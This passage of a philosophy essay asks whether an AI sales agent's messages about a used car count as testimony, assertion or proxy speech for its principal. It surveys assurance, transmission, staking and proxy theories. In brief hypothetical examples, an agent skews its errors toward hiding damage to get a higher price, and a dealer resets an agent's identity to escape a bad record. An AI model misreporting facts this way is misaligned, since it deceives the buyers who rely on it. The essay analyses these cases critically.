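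This fits how trust feels, but it is less clear that it makes trust a source of reasons. *The epistemology of testimonial trust* sets out a dilemma. If an assurance gives a reason by itself, then unreliable people could create reasons merely by trusting one another. If it gives a reason only when the speaker is reliable, then her reliability already seems to supply the reason. Hinchman shares much of Faulkner's outlook but disagrees with him here. He thinks the reason must come from the speaker's reliability, which the listener's trust may help bring about, not from the trust itself.

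If Ana's word is evidence, Ben can weigh it against the slightly wrong shade of the door panel, as he would weigh two conflicting instrument readings. Maitra and Nolan complain that assurance theorists haven't explained how to weigh a reason that isn't evidence. Faulkner (2020), in *Testimony and Trust*, borrows an answer from Arnon Keren, who holds that trusting someone gives a person a reason to disregard contrary evidence. That describes loyalty to an accused friend rather well, but it would be poor advice for Ben, who can see that the door panel doesn't match.

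Faulkner's strongest argument against Lackey is that her theory treats the reliability of a speaker's statement as a basic fact, when it needs explaining. Normally, he says, a statement is reliable because the speaker has decided to tell the listener what she knows and so has taken responsibility for his believing the truth. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Knowledge on Trust* reports a similar complaint against Hume's followers, who rely on speakers' honesty without explaining why speakers commit themselves to telling the truth. Faulkner's account of why people are reliable is persuasive. But a statement can be reliable for other reasons, for instance because software copied it from a well-kept database, and his argument doesn't show that reliability of that kind is worth less to the person who depends on it.

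### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Faulkner's good case requires a speaker who knows what she is talking about. So does the everyday picture of learning from others. As *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) describes it, we learn from a speaker because she already has the knowledge we are after. On this transmission view, testimony passes knowledge on but never creates it, so a listener can know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Defenders often compare testimony with memory, since people can't remember what they never knew.

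Lackey's best-known counterexample involves a creationist schoolteacher called Stella. She has read the textbooks on evolution, but her faith keeps her from believing them. In a biology lesson she tells her class of nine- and ten-year-olds that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. The children seem to know this even though Stella doesn't, since knowing something requires believing it. If so, testimony can give listeners knowledge that the speaker lacks.

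A defender of transmission can reply that the biologists behind the textbooks knew, so Stella passed on their knowledge without having it herself. In another of Lackey's cases, there is no earlier person who knew. An optician tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is wrong about her, but she has no reason to distrust him. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells Fred about it. Lackey holds that Persia doesn't know there was a badger, because the warning should have stopped her from believing her eyes, but that Fred does know, because he never heard about the drops. The case works only if a misleading warning can keep a person from knowing what she plainly saw, which not everyone will grant.

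Suppose that Ana's agent, like a gauge, knows nothing. If it copied "no accidents" from the report of a mechanic who inspected the car, a transmission theorist who accepts the reply about the biologists can say that the mechanic's knowledge reached Ben through the agent. But if it wrote the sentence because advertisements for similar cars usually contain one like it, there was no knowledge to pass on. Ben could still come to know that the car is undamaged, in the way he knows from the gauge how much petrol is in the tank, provided he has grounds for thinking the agent is reliable. Maitra and Nolan observe that it would be foolhardy to believe the reading of an old barometer from a garage sale without checking the instrument, even if it worked perfectly.

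If Lackey is right, the agent's ignorance matters less than whether its statements are reliable and whether Ben does his part. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of her book, describes her position as "dualist", meaning that speaker and listener must both contribute. The listener needs some reason of his own to rely on the source, though not a strong one. Stella's case, however, doesn't settle whether a speaker must be there to answer for what she says, because Stella is there. She doesn't believe what she tells the class, but a child who asks "How do you know?" can get an answer, even if it is only the name of the textbook.

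### Reputation as a stake

Maitra and Nolan think they can keep what is attractive in the assurance view while treating a person's word entirely as evidence. If Dean bets money that it will rain tomorrow, his bet is some evidence of rain, since he had a reason to look into it first, and a larger bet is better evidence. On their staking view, someone who tells people something bets her reputation in the same way, because others will be readier to believe her next time if she is right and less ready if she is wrong. Her choice to speak is therefore a sign that what she says is true.

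The view explains why a friend's word is better evidence than a stranger's, since friends have more to lose by misleading each other. Saying "Take my word for it" raises the stake. Anonymous sources deserve more caution because they risk less. Someone who speaks at gunpoint or while asleep stakes nothing, which accounts for Moran's observation that it matters whether a speaker chose to speak. The eavesdropper is no longer a puzzle either, because Earl can see what the man in the office is risking as well as Kate can.

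This view also implies that Ana's word should count for very little, because she stakes very little when she sells one car to a man she will probably never meet again. Used-car buyers tend to behave as if this were true. A seller with a public rating has more to lose. But Stapel had a great deal to lose and lied for years, so a large stake doesn't prove honesty.

Like reputation, the prospect of a challenge can make a speaker careful, as Nickel suggested. Despite his criticism, Schmitt accepts much of this. He grants that people have a motive to be cautious about giving assurances when they know others will believe them, and that someone's willingness to take responsibility shows confidence, which is a weak sign of truth. So the critics can agree that a guarantee supports belief, but they think it does so only in the way evidence does.

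### A hundred used cars

If a guarantee is evidence, we should be able to say how strong it is. In an invented example, 80 of 100 second-hand cars have never been in an accident. Before hearing from a car's owner, Ben should be 0.8 confident that the car is accident-free. Owners of accident-free cars always say so, so how much an owner's word should raise Ben's confidence depends on how often owners of the other 20 cars say the same.

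Suppose sellers expect buyers to come back with questions, and only 20% of those with damaged cars lie, which makes four false claims. Ben will hear "never been in an accident" about 84 cars, and it will be true of 80 of them, so his confidence should rise to 80/84, or about 0.95. Now suppose sellers expect never to hear from the buyer again, and 80% of those with damaged cars lie. The claim is then true of 80 cars out of 96, so Ben's confidence should rise only to about 0.83.

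In the final case, an AI agent describes all the cars. Nobody is accountable for what it says, but its error rate is only 5% for both damaged and undamaged cars. It will call 76 of the 80 undamaged cars and one of the 20 damaged cars accident-free.

| Who describes the cars | Cars described as accident-free | Of these, really accident-free | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers, 20% of those with damaged cars lie | 84 | 80 | 0.95 |
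| Sellers, 80% of those with damaged cars lie | 96 | 80 | 0.83 |
| Unanswerable agent, 5% errors | 77 | 76 | 0.99 |

If the more honest sellers are honest because they might face awkward questions, that prospect accounts for the considerable difference between 0.83 and 0.95. The agent does better than both groups without it. Sellers would match the agent only if no more than about one in nineteen owners of damaged cars lied.

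Much depends on which cars the agent gets wrong. Suppose it still makes five mistakes in a hundred, but all of them are about damaged cars, perhaps because its instructions are to get a high price. It will then call 85 cars accident-free and be right about 80 of them, a rate of 0.94, which is slightly worse than that of the more honest sellers. Ben also has to know roughly how often the agent errs and in which direction. A buyer dealing with a stranger's agent for the first time usually doesn't know either.

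Suppose he does know the figure, and it is 0.99. On the evidential view, the agent is the best of the three sources. Lackey could agree, since the agent's statements are reliable and Ben has a reason to rely on them. Nobody has staked a reputation on the agent's words, but Maitra and Nolan also accept a good track record as a way for words to be evidence. On all these theories, Ben can know that the car is undamaged.

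Moran would say that Ben has strong evidence but that nobody has told him anything. Moran could still accept that Ben knows, because, as Graham notes, Moran says little about when a listener gains knowledge. McMyler would add that when Ben's sister asks how he knows, he can't refer her to anyone. He has to defend his belief himself by citing the agent's record, which is strong enough for him to do it well.

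On Faulkner's account, the answer depends on why Ben believes the message. If he knows that a machine wrote it and relies on the machine's record, he is treating the machine as he would a thermometer, and his evidence is good. But if he thinks Ana wrote it and believes it because he trusts her, he presumes that someone recognised his need to know and decided to tell him the truth, and nobody did. He then has only a rationalizing reason, although the message is almost certainly true. Faulkner finds a related requirement in Tyler Burge, who follows Reid on this question. Burge thinks a listener may accept what he hears by default, but doesn't gain knowledge unless the speaker is rational, sincere and justified in what she says. On the strict transmission view, Ben can't know that the message is true on the agent's word, even if he is aware that the agent is a machine, though he can know it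 from the machine's record.

So if Faulkner or the transmission theorists are right, a listener who takes an agent's message for a person's word may not get the knowledge that an honest and well-informed seller would have given him, no matter how accurate the agent is. If the evidential, staking or reliability theorists are right, he loses no knowledge as long as he has grounds for relying on the source, only what a seller would have owed him. That second loss is the same on every theory. It matters most to the one buyer in 77 whose car turns out to be damaged, because he has nobody to ask why he heard otherwise.

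## Can an AI agent answer for its own statements?

A buyer whose car turns out to be damaged could still write back to the agent. It would probably apologise at once, explain where the claim came from and correct it, much as an honest seller would. But many philosophers deny that the agent has answered for anything. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) go further and argue that the agent never told the buyer anything.

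### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine can't assert anything and so can't give testimony. Their first premise, taken from Robert Brandom, is that asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible. Their second is that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. Writers on AI ethics already worry about a "responsibility gap", where a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be blamed. Sparrow and Flenady think the same facts create a "testimony gap".

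Brandom holds that a claim gets its meaning from what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who says an object is pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. Some of the consequences are actions. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running, doesn't grasp what the words mean. So a speaker who makes a claim takes on commitments, and other people keep track of them. They may criticise her for contradicting herself, stop consulting her or, if she is a professional who has made a gross error, formally punish her.

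Sparrow and Flenady quote several philosophers who accept the second premise for different reasons. Some say that machines have no mental states, others that algorithms are only tools. Sparrow and Flenady's own reason is that we can hold someone responsible only if we can distinguish remorse from, say, irritation at the consequences, and we do this by attending to faces, voices and bodily movements. They ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this reason is controversial, but their argument needs only the conclusion that machines are not moral agents.

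AI agents have weakened one of Sparrow and Flenady's supporting points. They observe that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but couldn't stop at a red light, so it couldn't back up its words with actions. Ana's agent can back up some of its words. After telling Ben that the car is reserved, it could take down the listing and turn other buyers away. But according to Sparrow and Flenady, Ben couldn't hold it responsible if it failed to do so. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise.

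### The parrot and the person who vouches

Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A person who hears it can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a photocell. When a human observer reports something red, she can also use what he said as a premise in her own reasoning. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output, however fluent, is like the squawk.

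The parrot example fits poorly with another of Sparrow and Flenady's claims, that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for it, which means taking responsibility for it. The parrot's squawk is good evidence for anyone who knows the bird. Sparrow and Flenady partly allow for this when they say that a person may watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs match the facts and form beliefs accordingly, but that she is responsible for doing so. On that reading, Ben could study the agent's record and rely on it at his own risk. Their claim then becomes that some person must answer for relying on the machine, which is weaker than calling its output worthless and much easier to accept.

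They think people overlook the gap because someone has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else uses it. A driver who trusts a fuel gauge is relying on the people who designed, made and tested it. Vouching turns an output into a claim that someone may have to defend. If Ana reads the agent's message about the accident and adopts it as her own, Ben can ask her how she knows.

Ana can't then pass responsibility to the agent by replying that it said so. Sparrow and Flenady borrow the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between justifying a claim and excusing oneself for making it. Ana's reply could at most excuse her. To justify the claim, she would need to give reasons for thinking the agent reliable. In Nickel's library example, Frost could refer a challenger to the librarian, but when the source is a machine, the last person in the chain keeps the responsibility.

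According to Sparrow and Flenady, to be entitled to vouch for a machine, a person usually needs some way to check that it is working properly. She usually also needs standing with other people, for example through a professional association or a history of sound judgement. She doesn't need to understand everything inside the machine, and having seen it work reliably may be enough. Ana has used her agent for only one sale, so she hardly qualifies. If Ben holds her responsible anyway, she may fairly object that she never endorsed the claim and couldn't have checked how the agent arrived at it.

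The wider community decides who may vouch for what, and it can change its mind. Brandom's model is the common law, in which a judge's ruling guides later judges, who may also overturn it. A society might let engineers vouch for a system and later decide that this was irresponsible. Sparrow and Flenady therefore say that the gap can only be "plastered over", never closed. But communities also change their minds about which human experts to believe, so this doesn't set machines apart. Their better reason is that a machine can never take over any responsibility from the person who vouches for it.

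### Can anyone sanction a machine?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also deny that current AI systems make assertions, but they require less than moral agency. The system's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means, roughly, that their purpose is to be true or informative, and the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it.

A language model trained only to predict the next piece of text fails the first requirement, because the function of its sentences is to be probable. Butlin and Viebahn accept that its sentences may gain a descriptive function if developers then tune it for correctness or for "groundedness", which means keeping to its sources. But they think that even a tuned model fails the second requirement.

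Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, describe Butlin and Viebahn's account, on which people can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. People can track how often a chatbot is right, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this because human ratings shape them during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot.

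Butlin and Viebahn illustrate this with a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but nobody would say they are punishing it, or that it makes assertions. Butlin and Viebahn don't define what it takes to have interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They suggest a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or in its surroundings.

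The requirement can't be that a sanction is possible every time someone speaks. Lawlor's dying woman has almost nothing left to lose, yet her listener learns something from her confession. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that she still counts as a speaker because she is the kind of being whom others can sanction. But then fear of a sanction doesn't explain why anyone should believe her confession.

### Respect between speakers

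A third argument begins with an example of bad manners. Suppose you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether they need help. They begin to explain, and you reply that you were only curious and wish them luck. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) uses this example to show that conversation creates obligations. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, Almotahari treats ideal conversation as a cooperative activity in which each person has "discursive respect" for the other, meaning a disposition to give proper weight to what the other wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Anyone who receives such respect in a cooperative activity ought to return it.

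If you close a browser tab while a language model is halfway through its answer, you don't owe it an apology. Almotahari concludes from this that the model has no discursive respect for you, because if it did, you would owe it respect in return. Giving one's word requires the ability to cooperate in this way, so present language models can't assert anything in the strict sense.

The argument depends heavily on the example of the browser tab. Some users feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who dislike hurting animals in video games while knowing that the animals aren't real. Almotahari also suggests that we owe the models nothing because nobody can make them "feel small". But walking away from a helpful person would be unfair even if no rudeness could hurt them, so this can't be the whole explanation. The judgement about manners is easier to accept in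 Ben's case. If he stops replying to the agent, he needn't apologise to it, though he may owe Ana a message if she has kept Friday free for him.

Almotahari allows that people can learn things from AI. Language models might pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do, or as monkeys do with their calls. An opponent may ask why it matters how knowledge is passed on, since a passenger learns the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. Almotahari answers that if the computer's announcement doesn't depend on cooperation, it passes on knowledge differently from a person who gives her word. That seems right, but a passenger who only wants to know the gate number can reasonably ignore the difference, and if the number is wrong, she will complain to the airline in either case.

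### A lesser assertion or a useful fiction

The problem may lie in the theories of testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, objects that philosophers have built their accounts around human speakers. They assume that anyone who testifies has intentions, can be assessed as a rational and responsible person, and can be trusted, not merely relied on, which excludes machines from the start. Lackey's definition of hearer testimony seems to cover the message Ben received, but Freiman points out that Lackey elsewhere reserves testimony for persons. Elizabeth Fricker calls automatic train announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that a passenger who learns they are automatic still has grounds to believe them.

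Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state or imply that something is so. An AI system must have generated it with no human directly involved. Receiving it must feel like receiving testimony from a person. A recorded safety message fails the second condition, as does a brother's text that a phone reads aloud. The message about Ana's car meets all three.

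This lets philosophers talk about what Ben learned without pretending that the agent is a person, but it doesn't give him anyone to complain to. Freiman agrees that machines lack intentions and can't bear responsibility, and traces that responsibility to the people and institutions behind them. There may be many of these, and Freiman leaves how they should share the responsibility to later work. Under the third condition, an output also counts more clearly as AI-testimony the more human it seems, even if nobody has taken more responsibility for it.

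Williams and Bayne prefer to say that chatbots make "proto-assertions". A toddler who says "Zoo!" when asked what she did today may not fully understand the word or the rules of assertion, but she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says they went to the zoo. Chatbots likewise have some of the relevant abilities, since they defend and explain their claims and withdraw them when challenged. They may also have something like beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted that activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. If chatbots also meet two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions for sanctions, Williams and Bayne take that as further evidence that they are partway to assertion.

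The comparison with toddlers is persuasive about language but less so about responsibility. A toddler usually has a parent nearby who can say whether they went to the zoo, and people don't rely on a toddler's word for major decisions. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton separates language from responsibility. A system is "norm-sensitive" if it follows the rules of conversation and adjusts when it breaks them. A speaker is "norm-responsible" if she recognises the rules as binding on her and her claims as her own. A model that has named Sydney as Australia's capital will apologise when a user corrects it, and may then make the same mistake in its next conversation. Leighton therefore thinks that language models genuinely take part in conversation, but that the commitments their sentences express belong to developers, deployers and users.

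Another group of philosophers compares talking to a chatbot with make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but that people play a game in which they have meaning, much as a banana on stage can serve as Brutus's dagger. Such games can teach people real facts. If someone tells you that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you learn where the town is without believing that Italy is a boot. Joseph Weizenbaum built a simple chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he worried that his program induced delusions. Mallory defends her on the grounds that she was only imagining that she had someone to talk to.

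She knew that ELIZA was a program, but Ben may think that Ana is writing to him. If so, he is mistaken rather than playing a game. Mallory allows that some people are deluded about chatbots, so this doesn't refute the theory, but make-believe explains an openly labelled chatbot better than an agent that writes under its principal's name.

In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, Fisher applies the idea to responsibility. He argues that AI agents are not truly accountable but can be accountable within a fiction their developers create, which may help to fill responsibility gaps. Developers can also make it part of the fiction that the agent is not responsible, which would make it clear who is. This second use seems more helpful for Ben, since a fictional debtor can't give him his money back. A notice that Ana stands behind the agent's statements would be useful because it was true, and Ben would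 know whom to ask for his money.

Another view is that the agent makes assertions by proxy for its principal. Löhr (2025) rejects this for chatbots in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* and concludes that we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our notion of responsibility.

### Relying on an instrument

A simpler account may be that people rely on an AI agent as they rely on a gauge. Almotahari draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and indicators, which we learn from by observing them. Mallory, too, compares learning from chatbots with learning from measuring devices and scientific models.

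But an agent is unlike a fuel gauge, which measures one quantity and which its maker can check at every level from empty to full. Ben can ask the agent about accidents, the timing belt and Ana's reasons for selling, and it may be excellent on accidents but guess at Ana's reasons in the same confident tone. The agent also has instructions to get a good price, which a fuel gauge does not. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. To rely on the agent as an instrument, Ben would need to know its record on each kind of question, and on sales in which it had similar instructions.

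The comparison to an instrument works even less well for the message that Ana would hold the car until Friday. If we treat that message as an instrument's output, it is a forecast of what Ana will do, and the agent had little basis for making one.

### Would a lasting identity help?

Ana's agent may exist only for this sale, but some designers want agents to last much longer. *Synergy* (2026) describes a design meant to preserve an agent's recognisable identity across its memory, skills, obligations and relationships, so that others can judge the agent by its record instead of its claims. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes permanent public records of misbehaviour. These schemes are new, and in November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether identity systems for agents would prove effective or practical at scale.

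A lasting identity would make an agent's credibility easier to track, provided the record covers that particular agent. One model may write for thousands of sellers with different instructions, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of Ana's agent. A record of a single conversation is too short to be useful. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an AI system's actions to a human being, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into separate agents with stable, coherent goals. Only thick identity would give Ben a particular agent to track.

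Memory would help an agent meet Butlin and Viebahn's second condition. An agent that had lost standing over a false accident history could check the official records next time. Leighton doubts that this makes it responsible, because "retrieval is not ownership". For Leighton, a responsible agent would have to recognise its earlier reasoning as its own, let it constrain what it did later, and defend, revise or withdraw it when a conflict arose. These look like requirements that engineers could try to meet, and Leighton says that this part of the analysis concerns only current systems. But Leighton also says that better training won't turn a tool into a responsible agent, because the difference between them is conceptual. If an agent reliably did all three things, a critic who still denied that it was responsible would need to say what was missing.

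The hardest condition to meet is that losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. We could give the thermometer a serial number, a memory of every reading and a public page listing its errors. It would be easier to track and might recalibrate sooner, but a bad entry on the page still wouldn't harm it. An agent with goals may be different. If its goal is to sell cars, a record that drives buyers away frustrates that goal. Whether this is bad for the agent depends on whether having a goal is enough to count as caring about something, and Butlin and Viebahn leave that open.

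*How to Count AIs* treats sanctions as a way to change behaviour. It assumes that agents will pursue goals in ways their principals can't predict, and argues that the law will need the option of holding agents accountable, alongside their principals or instead of them. Otherwise, it says, the law would be like a legal system that could hold Walmart, but not the employee, liable for an employee's murderous rampage. Such sanctions could work on anything that adjusts its behaviour in response to penalties, whether or not it feels them. They would give Ben better evidence, as a seller's stake in her reputation does, but wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone owes him an apology.

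Even as an incentive, a bad reputation works only if it lasts. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies agents whose controllers can abandon one identity and create another. Suppose, in an invented example, that a dealer's agent earns $50 more per car because of its good record, and that hiding an accident would bring in an extra $400 once. If buyers always find out, and a new identity needs 20 sales to earn the same trust, the lie costs the dealer $1,000 in later sales and doesn't pay. If five sales are enough, the lie costs only $250, and the dealer comes out $150 ahead. The dealer might also run several agents at once and keep one agent's record clean. Such a record would not restrain Ana, who has only one car to sell.

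Accountability can be more about learning, trust and better future conduct than about punishment. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield, 2026) stresses these aims and asks what it would take for software agents to give accounts of what they did and demand them from others. If an agent told Ben that it had copied the accident claim from a similar listing, and then corrected the claim, it would give him a reason and a correction, both of which he could fairly demand from a seller. He might also want an apology and compensation. The agent could write the words of an apology, but these philosophers disagree about whether they would count as one, and it could pay him only with money that somebody had given it.

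### What turns on moral agency

Laukyte, a legal scholar, argues that we can ascribe responsibility and even personhood to any agent, including a machine, that reasons and can interact intelligently with other agents. If Laukyte is right, Sparrow and Flenady's second premise is false and the testimony gap disappears for such agents. Freiman would lose the reason for tracing all responsibility back to people, and Fisher would no longer need a fiction to call an agent accountable.

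Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion could still hold if these failed. They require interests, which a being can have without being a moral agent, as a dog does. A conscious machine with no grasp of right and wrong might therefore be open to sanctions, while a machine that reasoned well about ethics but cared about nothing might not be. Almotahari's argument depends on whether we owe a machine respect, which is also a different question from whether it can do wrong.

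Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, makes an argument that doesn't rely on morality. Tiehen argues that language models can't learn or understand causal relations, so they can't understand other minds, and therefore can't form the intentions that speech acts require. The models do fairly well on tests of reasoning about other minds, but Tiehen attributes this to a different mechanism from the human one. New evidence could weaken this argument more easily than the others. An agent that lowers a price and checks whether buyers reply is running a small experiment on cause and effect, so the claim about causal relations is harder to defend for agents than for models that only read text.

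The instrument view doesn't depend on whether the agent is a moral agent, has interests or understands Ben. None of these affects whether he can know from the agent's record that the car is undamaged. Moral agency does affect whom he may blame if the message is false. Even if Laukyte is right and he may blame the agent, Ana might also have to answer for the message, as an employer sometimes must for an employee.

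## When do an AI agent's words count as its principal's?

People are often responsible for words that somebody else spoke or chose. A diplomat speaks through an interpreter, a manager signs a letter that a secretary drafted, a minister leaves reporters' questions to a press officer, and a lawyer accepts a settlement for a client. Philosophers call this proxy speech, in which one party's words count as another's statement or promise. If an AI agent can be Ana's proxy, Ben can hold Ana responsible for what it says, whether or not the agent can be responsible for anything itself.

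In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) remarks that the words we speak are often not our own, and he divides the speaker into separate roles. According to EMCA Wiki, a reference site for research on conversation, the "animator" is the person speaking, the "author" selected the words, and the "principal" is the one whose ideas or beliefs they express. One person usually fills all three roles. An interpreter, however, voices a diplomat's speech and chooses its wording in the second language, while the position is the diplomat's, even if a speechwriter composed the original. A secretary who writes a letter stating a manager's position is its author, but the manager is the principal. A press officer or a lawyer is both animator and author, but still speaks for someone else.

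An AI agent that passes on Ana's exact sentence is only its animator. When it drafts for her, it is also an author. When it works from standing instructions or just a goal, it writes and sends messages she never sees. Goffman's terms don't determine whether those messages state Ana's position, and matching her views isn't enough to make them do so. If a neighbour correctly tells Ben that Ana wants £8,000 for the car, Ana still hasn't told Ben anything.

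### What makes someone a spokesperson

Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017) describes how one party's act can count as another's under the right conditions. When the US Senate ratifies a treaty, for example, the United States has entered into it. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* applies this to speech and sets two conditions. The principal must authorise the spokesperson, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know that this person has that authority. The spokesperson's words then commit the principal as if he had said them himself, even if he is asleep, unconscious or dead at the time.

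The spokesperson's own beliefs don't affect whether the words count as the principal's. If Richard Nixon's spokesman repeated something Nixon knew to be false, Ludwig would attribute the lie to Nixon, not the spokesman. Many people would also blame a spokesman who knew it was false, but they would still want Nixon to retract it.

When a spokesperson reads out a prepared statement, it is easy to attribute the words to the principal. But most spokespeople also have to answer questions, and Ludwig separates the gist of their answers from the wording. In 2015 Marie Harf of the US State Department, asked how the government would defeat the Islamic State, began, "Well, I think there's a few stages here." Through her, the administration asserted that its plan had several stages, not that Harf thought so. A principal may disavow any detail more specific than he meant to convey, or anything beyond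 the authority he gave. He may also endorse such words afterwards, and in many settings his silence amounts to endorsement if he knows what his spokesperson said and has had a chance to object.

Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, argues that a spokesperson can make an assertion for a group even on a matter nobody in the group has considered. In her example, the tobacco company Philip Morris tells its spokesperson that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. A reporter asks whether smoking causes disease X, which nobody at the company has ever heard of, and the spokesperson says it doesn't. Lackey holds that Philip Morris has now asserted this, because the spokesperson had authority to speak about the safety of smoking, a domain that includes disease X but not, for example, the company's finances.

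Lackey also distinguishes a rogue spokesperson from a bad one. A rogue speaks outside her authority or uses the occasion to speak for herself, as a whistleblower might, so the principal can disown what she says. A bad spokesperson has the authority but is careless or draws the wrong inference. Her words still belong to the principal, who has to retract them rather than disown them. Lackey notes that someone who hires a sloppy attorney may end up accepting a settlement she didn't want.

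Suppose Ana told her agent to answer buyers' questions about the car but never mentioned accidents. On Ludwig's account, she could disavow the agent's claim about accidents because it is more definite than anything she intended. The exception would be if she had given the agent something like a general power of attorney, which lets a representative create commitments the principal didn't foresee. Lackey would say that the claim is Ana's and that the agent is a bad spokesperson. Lackey's view is fairer to Ben, who asked about accidents because the answer mattered to him. If sellers could disown every specific answer, they would be committed only to generalities. Ludwig himself observes that the vagueness of a spokesperson's authority is useful to principals because it lets them revise afterwards what was said for them.

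The two also disagree about the audience's role. Lackey imagines a police chief who appoints a woman, Jane, as spokesperson in a town so sexist that nobody will accept her. Lackey thinks Jane speaks for the department anyway. Ludwig replies that the wider legal system still recognises her, even if the town doesn't. Unlike the townspeople, Ben may not know there is a spokesperson to accept or reject. His ignorance can hardly release Ana from responsibility for what the agent says, because she could then avoid that responsibility by hiding the agent from him.

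### Putting a machine in the role

Lackey's account requires the spokesperson to intend to convey the information, a condition that software may not meet. In a footnote, Lackey describes a committee whose three members each upload something to an automated system, which combines the entries and publishes a conclusion that none of them has seen. She denies that the conclusion is the committee's assertion, except in an extended sense, because nobody intended to convey it. The members could learn something from it, just as Ana could learn from her agent's messages what it had been telling people about her car.

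Several philosophers have still tried to fit machines into the role. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel 2013), written well before current language models, argues that the machine supplies the content of its speech, while the person or company that deploys it supplies the force, which makes the words a claim or a promise. Nobody at Google composed or foresaw its directions for driving from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, whereas the designer of a thermometer can predict what it will show at any temperature. Nickel compares the arrangement to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy wholemeal flour and lets her pick the brand. She needs only enough skill for the errand, and anyone who wonders why she bought flour should ask her father.

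Nickel doesn't think an AI agent's words automatically count as its principal's. A company whose system sold airline tickets at yesterday's prices might argue that the agreements didn't reflect its intentions, which would leave nobody responsible for them. Nickel expects laws and conventions to settle who is responsible in such cases.

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, offer a more exact rule. A proxy speaks for its principal when it stays within commitments the principal already has. A state that taxes income at 6% is already committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, so an official who writes to demand the money only carries out that commitment. Green and Michel think the official needs only an "objective", meaning a representation of how the world is to be changed, rather than the elaborate intentions that philosophers usually require of a speaker.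 A system might have an objective without being conscious. Their example is RobotCop, an imaginary police robot that questions speeding drivers and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros.

Green and Michel contrast RobotCop with Traffic I, a simpler system that photographs speeding cars and posts fines in the municipality's name. They doubt that Traffic I asserts anything, because it has no objectives. But a driver fined by mistake would complain to the municipality whichever system had sent the fine, and the municipality could hardly reply that Traffic I was too simple to have made a claim. For the person who receives the letter, the machine's sophistication matters less than who authorised it to write. Green and Michel resist this view because almost anything can be deputised, which would make proxy speech too easy. They answer that being appointed may be enough to perform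 some ceremonial acts, but not to warn or assert.

Their rule works for the price of Ana's car. If she has advertised it at £8,000, an agent that quotes £8,000 is acting on a commitment she already has. The rule doesn't work for "Ana will hold it until Friday", which would create a new commitment. To make that commitment, the agent would need the kind of power Ludwig compares to a power of attorney, because permission to describe a car doesn't include permission to reserve it. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, makes the related criticism that Lackey's account doesn't distinguish assertions from other speech acts.

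These philosophers also disagree about whom the machine speaks for. Nickel says it speaks for the deployer. Green and Michel write of the machine's "human creators" and read Nickel as meaning the engineers. Yet in their own examples, the speaker is the state or town that deployed the system. Other versions of the view allow designers, deployers or both. Butlin and Viebahn say that AI systems can generate proxy assertions for human agents, which could include users.

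If Ana used a selling app, Nickel's rule attributes the agent's words to the app's owner, who deployed the agent but knows nothing about her car. It makes more sense to attribute them to Ana, because the owner offered her the agent to speak for her and Ben was buying from her. The owner may still be responsible for supplying sellers with an agent that makes up accident histories.

### Löhr's objection

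Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple voice assistants. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon, rather than Alexa, owes you an apology. He objects to applying the account to an imagined successor, Alexa 2.0, which runs the house, keeps its owner company and continues to learn from the owner after the sale. According to its manual, it will make mistakes at first and may need a year to adapt.

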